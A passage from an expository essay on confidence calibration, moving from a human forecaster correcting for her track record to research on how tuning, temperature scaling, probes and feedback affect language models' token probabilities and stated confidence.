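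The same thing can happen in larger groups. In Lewis's example, Adam has a credence of 0.8 and Beatrice and Charlie each start at 0.4. The average is about 0.53. But if Beatrice moves to 0.6 after hearing from Adam, and Charlie then averages their reports with his own view, he gets 0.6. Lewis concludes that the impression is usually more helpful to report publicly, and that the all-things-considered credence is usually for private use.

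This advice is for people who disagree with each other, and it doesn't neatly apply to a person correcting for her own record. The forecaster's corrected 70% is as much an independent impression as her original 90%, because the record she used was her own. If she calls her number an independent impression, her client still won't know whether she has corrected it.

She also shouldn't follow Lewis and report the earlier number by default. Max's listener already has his own impression and can do the averaging himself, but the forecaster's client can correct her 90% only if he has seen her record. If he hasn't, he'll be overconfident because she was. When several forecasters pool their opinions, the most useful number from her is usually the 70%, which takes account of her own record but not of the others' opinions. If a colleague she considers equally reliable says 50%, she might privately move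 to 60%, but she should still put 70% into the pool.

### When the listener corrects again

Now suppose the client has seen her record, in which her 90% forecasts came true 70% of the time and her 70% forecasts 60% of the time. His belief then depends on whether he guesses that she has already corrected for her overconfidence.

| What she says | He assumes it is uncorrected | He assumes it is corrected |
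| --- | --- | --- |
| "90%", uncorrected | 70% | 90% |
| "70%", corrected | 60% | 70% |

If a forecaster reports an already corrected figure of 70% and her listener takes it for an uncorrected one, he will correct it again, to 60%. This double discounting is the same mistake the forecaster would make if she corrected her own number twice, but it's harder to catch because each of them has made only one correction, and a reasonable one.

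The mistake can be expensive. Suppose the client will lose $100,000 if the bill fails, and can prevent the loss by spending $35,000 now. If the bill has a 70% chance of passing, his expected loss is $30,000, so he should keep his money. But if he lowers the chance to 60%, he calculates an expected loss of $40,000 and buys protection that isn't worth the price. A client who remembers only that she is "about 20 points too high" does worse, because he lowers her 70% to 50%. If 70% is right, his estimate is as far off as her uncorrected 90% and has the same expected Brier score, 0.25.

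A forecaster who expects this might say "I'm 90% sure" when her credence is 0.7, knowing that her client will look it up and arrive at 70%. Krauss discusses a similar case, in which a speaker who is 0.6 sure of something denies it to bring an overconfident listener down from 0.9 to about 0.6, and accepts that this isn't a lie. The forecaster also expects her client to end up with her own credence. But her report is insincere even if it works, because it expresses a credence of 0.9, which she doesn't have. It may also stop working once he tells somebody else that she is 90% sure.

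A forecaster would do better to word her report so that her client knows whether to correct it for overconfidence. "I am 70% sure" and "It is 70% likely" don't make this clear, because a forecaster who had never looked at her record could say either. "I feel 90% sure" works if the client has her calibration curve and understands that "feel" means she hasn't used it, but it will mislead a client who doesn't have the curve. "People like me are right 70% of the time here" shows that the figure comes from a record, so the client has no reason to correct it again. But he might treat it as a starting point and raise it because she sounds confident, even though the 70% already takes her confidence into account.

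The simplest safe wording is "70%, already corrected for my record." If she has also adjusted for her colleagues' opinions, she should say so, since the client may be about to ask them himself. If she has space for a longer answer, she can give both numbers by saying, "I felt 90% sure, and after checking my record I'm at 70%."

That last sentence is insincere if her credence is still 0.9. In that case she can say, "When I read the news I felt 90% sure, and forecasts I feel this sure about come true 70% of the time." This is sincere under all three descriptions, and it lets her client make the correction once. It leaves out her present credence, so he'll have to ask if he wants to know it.

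## What preference tuning does to a model's internal confidence

A language model can have the forecaster's problem, giving a token probability of 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time. Researchers can often find out where this gap came from by testing the model at different stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then usually continue the same kind of training on examples of good responses, a stage called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning typically comes last.

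The usual measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy is **expected calibration error** (ECE). Researchers group the model's answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2.

### Why next-token training produces calibrated probabilities

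In next-token training, the penalty for each token in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a certain kind of question has two possible answers, and the more likely one is right 70% of the time. If the model gives that answer probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7.

Now suppose developers instead give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which rises until *p* = 1.

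| Probability on the likelier answer | Average next-token penalty (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.70 |

The penalty works like the Brier score, under which the forecaster did best by reporting her credence, while the reward is like a quiz in which she has to pick one answer.

This explains calibration for single tokens, but a model can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the explanation to the meaning of answers. They ask a model the same question 50 times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's semantic confidence is 70%. It is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right 70% of the time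 on questions where it has this confidence.

Suppose a base model has 70% semantic confidence in its most common answer to certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could have lowered its training loss by making the most common answer slightly less likely whenever its semantic confidence was 70%. Training should already have found such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

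The rest of their account is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds the easy improvements, and that this one is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers, right or wrong, before it writes the first token. The model should be able to do this for simple trivia, but often not when it reasons in writing before it answers, because it can't predict at the start where the reasoning will lead.

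The researchers tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations, on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When base models reasoned before answering, they became underconfident on math. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. So tuning isn't the only thing that can distort a model's confidence, and sometimes the correction has to raise that confidence.

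### Why training for preferred answers need not preserve them

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) apply this contrast to the main tuning methods. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that make a response more likely if it scores better than expected. Even a slight advantage raises the response's probability at every update, so after many updates the model can be close to certain. DPO skips the scoring and trains on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. It trains the model to raise the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, compared with their starting probabilities. This objective doesn't tie either probability to how often the response is right.

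Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through GRPO, on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and further GRPO each made its confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the test, so the improvement might be smaller on other questions.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence of preference-tuned models to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a model that matched them would give A 70% of the probability it gives to the pair, but tuned models tend to give A more. The researchers argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Even a model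 that matched people's preferences perfectly might not be calibrated, because an answer that 70% of people prefer doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being true.

Another possible cause is the reward model, which developers train to predict people's preferences and then use to score responses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when people had originally rejected the response. The experiment tested stated confidence, so it doesn't directly explain changes in token probabilities.

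*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model scored plain answers highest, at 4.03, followed by emphatically worded answers at 0.82 and hedged answers at −1.86. A model tuned on those scores would learn to avoid hedges, but not to insist that it was certain.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One retrains the reward model to favor high stated confidence on preferred responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. With Llama3-8B, this lowered ECE on grade-school math problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The other repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

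adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.0 if it states 100%. An answer one point below average loses the same amounts. If 70% of a model's answers to some kind of question are one point above average and the rest are one point below, the model gets the highest average reward by always stating 100%, not 70%. This repair lowers calibration error in the researchers' tests, but unlike the Brier score, it doesn't make the accurate number the best one to state.

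Developers also have little reason to notice the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### How much damage researchers have measured

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see the lettered options, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also briefly tested a version tuned with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and found it very miscalibrated. Temperature scaling, a single adjustment to the model's probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration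 in ways this adjustment couldn't fix.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes calibration plots for the base model and the tuned model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but the tuned model was much further from perfect calibration. The plots don't show which stage of tuning was responsible.

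In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the training stages separately on LLaMA-7B. Contrary to the usual account, instruction tuning did most of the harm to calibration, and RLHF added no significant calibration error. The harm generally grew with each pass through the instruction data. It was worst with Alpaca, a set of similar-looking examples generated by a language model, and milder with examples written by thousands of volunteers.

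This result may reflect their setup more than RLHF in general. They ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, and they had already found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues got a different result when they compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was fairly well calibrated, while the version also trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated.

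Instruction tuning can harm calibration even though it uses the same penalty as base training, because the penalty only favors calibration on questions like those in the training data. A model that goes over a small, repetitive dataset several times can fit those examples better while becoming less calibrated on new questions. So preference tuning probably doesn't account for the whole calibration gap between a base model and its tuned version.

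Newer models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They used open-weight models rather than the strongest commercial ones because they needed both versions of each. They also tested whether the chat format, which labels text as coming from a user or an assistant, was the real cause.

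| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned and in chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning caused most of the increase, and the chat format added a little. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on average over the same two steps, but the tuned models' probabilities were a worse guide to which of their answers were right. The comparison treats tuning as one step, so it can't settle the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues.

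The loss of calibration may also depend on the type of question. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) likewise reports that instruction tuning made many measures of confidence less calibrated, but some improved on questions without a short list of options.

### Temperature scaling

The adjustment that worked for Kadavath and colleagues raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

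new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Researchers try different temperatures on questions with known answers and keep the one that gives the lowest calibration error. Changing the temperature never changes how the options rank by probability, so the model's preferred answer stays the same.

Temperature scaling at *T* = 2 takes the square root of each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "the bill will pass" and 0.1 to "the bill will fail". The square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, so the corrected probability of passing is 0.949 / (0.949 + 0.316), or 0.75. Splitting failure into "voted down" and "withdrawn", at 0.05 each, gives them square roots of 0.224 each and lowers the corrected probability of passing to 0.68.

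| Options sharing the remaining 0.1 equally | 0.9 becomes, at *T* = 2 | 0.9 becomes, at *T* = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Two | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Three | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The last column uses the temperature that Kadavath and colleagues chose. With two options, it lowers the model's confidence from 90% to about 70%, almost the same correction as the one from the forecaster's record. With four options, the model's confidence falls to 55%.

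So this method avoids Kadane and Fischhoff's theorem by not giving a raw confidence of 0.9 a single corrected value. The disadvantage is that the corrected probability of the bill passing depends on how someone happened to divide up the ways it could fail. The method gives no reason to prefer 0.75 to 0.68. To find out which is closer, a researcher would need the model's record on questions with similar lists of options.

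A single temperature may also be too simple to correct a model's errors. With two options, a temperature that lowers 0.9 to 0.7 also lowers 0.6 to 0.54, but the forecaster's 60% forecasts needed no correction. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate temperature for each token because the distortion from RLHF varies. It reports calibration improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

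The raw number can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer, asked if it was correct, and measured the probability the models assigned to "true". That probability averaged about 16 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user. A correction fitted to one format could therefore be too large or too small for the other.

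A higher temperature also doesn't necessarily change how confident a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that even at the maximum temperature, models favored emphatic wording over hedges.

### Retraining for calibration

Xiao and colleagues change the model instead of adjusting its output. Their **calibration-aware fine-tuning** gives a preference-tuned model further supervised training on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They compared it with temperature scaling on four models:

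| Model | ECE after preference tuning | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after their fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points, and GPT-4 did not consistently prefer the models' responses from before or after the repair. But the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On a different dataset, temperature scaling was slightly better for the first two models, while fine-tuning was much better for the other two. The researchers picked models with notably poor calibration, so the first column doesn't show how much damage is typical.

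The researchers use a theoretical threshold to explain when a repair like this can work. The threshold is the accuracy of the most accurate model that could still have zero calibration error with current technology. If that accuracy were 60%, models below 60% would be in the calibratable regime, where they can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above 60% would be in the non-calibratable regime and, by the definition of the threshold, must have some calibration error. The researchers think preference-tuned models are usually in the calibratable regime, but they don't know where the threshold is for any real model.

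Heavier fine-tuning, which also trained the models on the text of the questions, raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%. Its ECE was 0.09 rather than 0.02, even though the training included a penalty for calibration error. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. Training on the calibration penalty alone produced almost no calibration error but only 25% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

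The threshold doesn't seem to limit what someone can *report* about a model's answers. If a model gets 83% of some set of questions right, a person could attach "83%" to every answer without changing any of them and be perfectly calibrated on that set, though the figure wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The limit must therefore be on what training can build into the model's own probabilities.

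### Whether token probabilities are estimates about the world

These repairs assume that a tuned model's token probability ought to match its chance of being right. The position paper *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025, revised 2026) argues that it shouldn't. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model asked to predict the next toss should always answer "heads" to be right as often as possible, so its token probability for "heads" should be close to 1. If asked instead for the probability of heads, it should answer "70%". On this view, it's "a category error" to call the token probability overconfident, because it describes which answer to give, not how likely that answer is to be true.

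Wagner and Abend don't think a base model's token probabilities are reliable estimates about the world either, because those probabilities reflect what people write. They match the world only where the text reports it faithfully. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

A base model that is well calibrated on trivia could still be badly calibrated on whether a bill will pass. People who write down the capital of France usually know it, but nobody writing before a vote knows the result, so what they write contains guesses, hopes and arguments.

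Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state a probability as part of its answer, unless someone trains a separate system to estimate it. They accept that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated today, but they think developers can improve them with ordinary tuning, because stating the right probability *is* giving the best answer. Making token probabilities match the chance of being right would work against training the model to give its best answer every time.

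Their argument explains why tuned models' token probabilities are too high, but those probabilities can still be informative. Across the five tuned models that Xie, Liu and Yao tested, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 81% of the time. The confidence scores came partly from the answers' probabilities and partly from asking the models whether their answers were correct. The success of temperature scaling also suggests that tuning often distorts the information in token probabilities without erasing it.

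If Wagner and Abend are right, a model that gives "yes" a token probability of 0.9 but states "70%" may not have two conflicting opinions about the bill. Similarly, if the forecaster's client accepted only "yes" or "no" and her credence in "yes" were 0.7 for each of a hundred bills, she should write "yes" every time. The client would be wrong to conclude that she was certain.

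## Whether a language model's stated confidence is a correction it makes itself

When a language model gives "yes" a token probability of 90% but states "70%", it seems to have done what the forecaster did. But it could have reached that number without correcting anything. Training might simply have taught it to say "70%" after questions about bills. To correct its own confidence, a model would have to meet three conditions:

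- It has a raw confidence in its answer.
- It has information about how often it is right when it has that confidence.
- The number it states depends on both.

The forecaster meets all three conditions. If the news had left her 60% sure, or if 80% of her 90% forecasts had come true, she would have given a different number.

### Whether a model has a raw confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

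A model's own reports are weak evidence that it has credences, or degrees of confidence, because models learn to imitate the way people talk about their confidence. A better argument is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment with commands like "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has credences about where things are. But it might only be using statistical patterns in language.

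Researchers have also built **probes**, small separate models that read information from a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Some probes tell true statements from false ones better than chance. Keeling and Street count this as evidence that language models have credences, but point out that a probe could do the same if the model had desires that happened to match the truth. And if the model does have beliefs, they may not come in degrees.

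The usual ways of measuring a model's credence also have problems:

- When a model states a number, it picks its words partly at random, so it could have stated a different one.
- When researchers ask the same question many times, the amount of agreement depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature. Keeling and Street suggest neutral settings that avoid this, but know of no mechanism that would make agreement match a credence.
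- Token probabilities belong to words, not propositions. "Sure" and "absolutely" affirm that the bill will pass just as "yes" does. Adding their probabilities together helps, but if a model gives "yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to turn those into one credence. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

With a person, we could settle some of this by offering a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the payment and may not care about it. They suggest looking for beliefs inside the model instead, and give four criteria for belief that an internal state can meet to varying degrees.

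- **Accuracy:** the probe's readings should be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, such as settled facts.
- **Coherence:** the probe should read about 0.1 for "The bill will not pass," and about 0.9 for a rewording of the original sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same probe should work on other subjects, such as geography.
- **Use:** the model's output should depend on the state. If someone edited the activations so that the probe read 0.1, the model should stop advising people to prepare for the new law.

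Some probes have failed badly on coherence. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France."

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, found a better candidate for raw confidence in simple two-way choices, such as which of two patches had more contrast or which of two cities had more people. The candidate is the gap between the two options' logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Among questions of equal difficulty, models were more likely to be right when the gap was larger. As questions got easier, the gap grew on right answers and usually shrank on wrong ones. That makes sense if the gap measures the strength of the model's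 evidence, because the evidence on an easy question will rarely favor the wrong answer strongly. In more complex visual tasks, the gap still helped to predict right answers but didn't show the full pattern.

The gap also affected what a model did. After making its contrast judgments, the model could keep or withdraw each answer, and was told to withdraw any with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers, mostly those with the smallest gaps. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. But the withdrawn answers were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold. The model ranked its answers well but acted as if it had little information about how often they were right, which a calibration curve would supply.

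These experiments also don't show whether the gap is already adjusted for unreliable evidence. Suppose some of the pictures are grainy. If the gap is adjusted for this, a gap of a given size will go with the same accuracy on grainy pictures as on clear ones; otherwise, it will go with lower accuracy on the grainy ones. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't distinguish these possibilities because they varied the strength and the reliability of the evidence together. So in simple tasks, models have something that works like confidence, though it may not be "raw". It is much less clear that a model has anything like this for the bill.

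### What a model does with its own record

A model can't tell from its answers alone how often it is right. *Position* (2026) notes that this requires an outside source of truth. Developers can use one in training, or someone can check the model's answers against it and put the results in the prompt, which is closer to giving a forecaster a record of her past accuracy.

The information would be useful because models make predictable errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The paper mentions that a model might refine its confidence in response to feedback, but only as a possibility.

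Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, tried this with four models. Each model first played 50 rounds of a game, answering multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and stating its confidence in each answer. An answer given at 90% confidence earned 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. A player who was right 70% of the time would average about 12 points a round by saying "90%" and 19 by saying "70%".

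The researchers then put the whole record in the model's prompt. For each round, the record listed the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score, along with running averages and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT". The model answered new questions from three other tests, with or without an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over those tests.

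| Model | Neither | Record only | Reasoning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.176 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.166 | 0.130 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning, which also raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 77.8%. A model that gets more answers right will be less overconfident even if its stated confidence stays the same. The record had a smaller effect, but it lowered ECE for every model, with and without reasoning. It barely changed average accuracy, so this smaller improvement probably came from changes in the models' stated confidence.

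On average, the record reduced calibration error by about a tenth without reasoning and about a fifth with it. If the forecaster had adjusted this little for her record, she would have gone from 90% to 88% or 86%. The models' small adjustment is partly excusable, because their record came from questions designed to produce mistakes and may not have applied to grade-school math.

### Correction or obedience

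A model that lowers its numbers after seeing the word "OVERCONFIDENT" may just be following a hint to sound less sure. Models do respond to such hints. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models how confident they were about a question, using eleven versions of a prompt, ten of which included a note encouraging a particular level of confidence. On some questions, the same model stated a confidence above 75% with one note and below 25% with another, although it had learned nothing new about the question or its own record.

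Following instructions of this kind doesn't reliably improve a model's calibration. Miao and Ungar also tested SteerConf, a method that combines the numbers a model gives under cautious and confident instructions. On competition math problems, it reduced expected calibration error for two models but raised it from 0.149 to 0.463 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a memory task in which feedback lowered models' stated confidence. Without feedback, the models were very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With feedback, the difference reversed but stayed very small.

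Results in *REHEARSE* suggest that the models learned only a general lesson from their records. A record of ten rounds worked about as well as one of fifty, and a hundred rounds sometimes made calibration worse. Ten rounds are far too few to show how often a model is right at each level of confidence.

Fang and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with a second scoring rule. Unlike the first, it doesn't reward honest reports, although they describe it as doing so. A right answer at confidence *c* earns *c* − 0.25 points, and a wrong one loses the same amount. A player who is right 70% of the time expects 0.4 × (*c* − 0.25) points, so she does best by claiming as much confidence as the game allows. A model that learned from these scores would have become more overconfident, but the two rules gave almost the same calibration, with an average difference in ECE of 0.011. The models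 were probably responding to something else in the record, perhaps their actual results or just the label.

A better test would use a record in which the answers a model gave with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time and those it gave with 60% confidence were right 75% of the time. A model that used the record would lower its confidence in the first group and raise it in the second, while one that only took the record as a reason for caution would lower both. Researchers could also show the model a false record to see whether its stated confidence shifted to match. The main experiments in *REHEARSE* include neither test, so they show that a record can improve a model's stated confidence, but not that the model uses the record to correct itself.

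### What the stated number depends on

Katherine Tian and colleagues gave an early reason in 2023 to think that models might correct themselves. According to the summary of their result in Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), preference-tuned models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it is still too high when someone just asks for a number. Self-correction would produce this pattern, but a stated number can be better calibrated than the token probability without being based on it, as a constant "70%" could be.

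Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict from a model's activations how often it would answer a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked reasonably well. Each probe reads along a direction in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine of the angle between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean they were the same and 0 that they were at right angles. The researchers conclude that models have information about their own accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence.

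A model's stated confidence could rise and fall with its accuracy signal even if the two lie in different directions, so the angle alone doesn't prove that they are unrelated. For example, height and weight are at right angles on a graph, but taller people still tend to weigh more. Changing the accuracy signal and seeing whether the stated confidence also changes would be more informative.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with what they did later. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It was then told that it could either give its answer to a user or say "I don't know." Kumaran used a score called AUROC to measure how well confidence predicted both this decision and whether the answer was right. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than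 a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In tests of four models on two benchmarks, confidence ratings on a labeled scale predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of eight cases. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness. Stated confidence showed the same mismatch in four models that reason before answering.

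So the number a model states depends partly on how ready it is to stand by its answer, and neither token probability nor how often the model is right explains that readiness. If token probability is the model's raw confidence, this is evidence against self-correction. But readiness to stand by an answer is roughly the kind of disposition that Ramsey took a credence to be, so it may be a better candidate for the model's credence than token probability is. In that case, the stated number is closer to a report of raw confidence than to a correction of it.

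Factors unrelated to reliability also affect the number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in uncertain situations 14% of the time in words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% on a numerical scale. The forecaster's record gives her no reason to be surer when a form asks for a number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence to a small group of model components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting just ten of them greatly improved calibration.

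According to Cacioli, another study led by Kumaran found that a model works out its stated confidence while writing the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when someone asks. This makes it less likely that the model corrects the number separately at that point, as the forecaster does when she opens her spreadsheet, but it could still adjust the number while writing the answer.

### Reasoning, training and outside adjustment

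A model's stated confidence could come to match its accuracy through reasoning when it answers, a habit learned in training, or an adjustment by someone else.

Reasoning gives a model the best chance to correct its confidence as the forecaster did. It could write that the answer seems 90% likely, note that such answers have been right 70% of the time, and state "70%". But it needs a record of its past accuracy to do this. In *REHEARSE*, reasoning without the record slightly worsened calibration for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B. It helped the other two models, largely because they could then solve math problems they had been getting wrong. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports little or no benefit from step-by-step reasoning when models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images.

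Miao and Ungar report that reasoning can even do harm. When a model rated its confidence and solved a problem in the same reply, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed at some layers, with a cosine as low as −0.63. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model reasons before stating its confidence.

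**Training** can teach a model to state better numbers without giving it a record to consult. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, which originally gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and set a target for its stated confidence, from 5% if every answer was wrong to 95% if every answer was right. (Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but it needs an answer key, because it counts right answers and not just matching ones.)

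Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. It kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model couldn't learn when to give a low number. The model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on randomly shuffled targets got 0.501. This version wasn't part of the registered plan, and training also lowered the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%.

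Even the successful version gave almost no confidence levels other than 5% and 95%. Its 95% answers were right 77.1% of the time, and its 5% answers 22.3% of the time. Anyone who knew this record could replace 95% with 77%, which is the kind of correction the forecaster makes but the model doesn't.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to get more finely graded numbers. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions to estimate whether an answer was right from the model's activations just before it answered. They then collected a model's written reasoning and answers, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and trained a base model from the same family on the result. For Qwen3-14B, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on similar trivia and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions.

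In one of their examples, the model wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. It said it was about 85% confident because it had heard this before but wasn't certain. The researchers changed 85% to 66% but kept the reasons. A model trained on such examples learns to give the same reasons for a different number, so its written reasoning isn't good evidence of how it reached that number.

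The probe was also better at predicting which questions a model tended to get right than at identifying the correct answer among several attempts at the same question. Its estimate is therefore more like a success rate for a type of question than a check of the particular answer.

A model trained this way resembles the forecaster after years of feedback have made her feel less sure. Her "70%" is an improved first impression, and she has nothing left to correct. Training may instead teach a model to compute a raw 90% and then lower it. To find out, researchers would have to change the raw signal inside the trained model and see whether the stated number moved along the calibration curve.

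In **outside adjustment**, someone other than the model corrects its confidence. Temperature scaling is one example. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes another, which fits a correction curve to a model's confidence and then has a language model rewrite the answer with suitable words such as "may" or "likely".

Miao and Ungar correct a model's stated confidence in a less obvious way. Their probe estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, and they adjust the estimate with a curve fitted to other questions. They then shift the model's activations along its confidence direction by the amount that should make it state the adjusted estimate. On competition math problems, this reduced expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The model produces the number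 itself, but the researchers' probe and curve determine what it should be, so the researchers act like an analyst who replaces an expert's judgments with recalibrated ones.

| Source of the corrected number | Where the information about reliability is | Human counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning with a record | In the prompt | The forecaster, who looks up her record and lowers her number |
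| Training | In the model's weights | A forecaster whose feelings of confidence have changed after years of feedback |
| Outside adjustment | In someone else's probe or curve | An analyst who replaces an expert's number |

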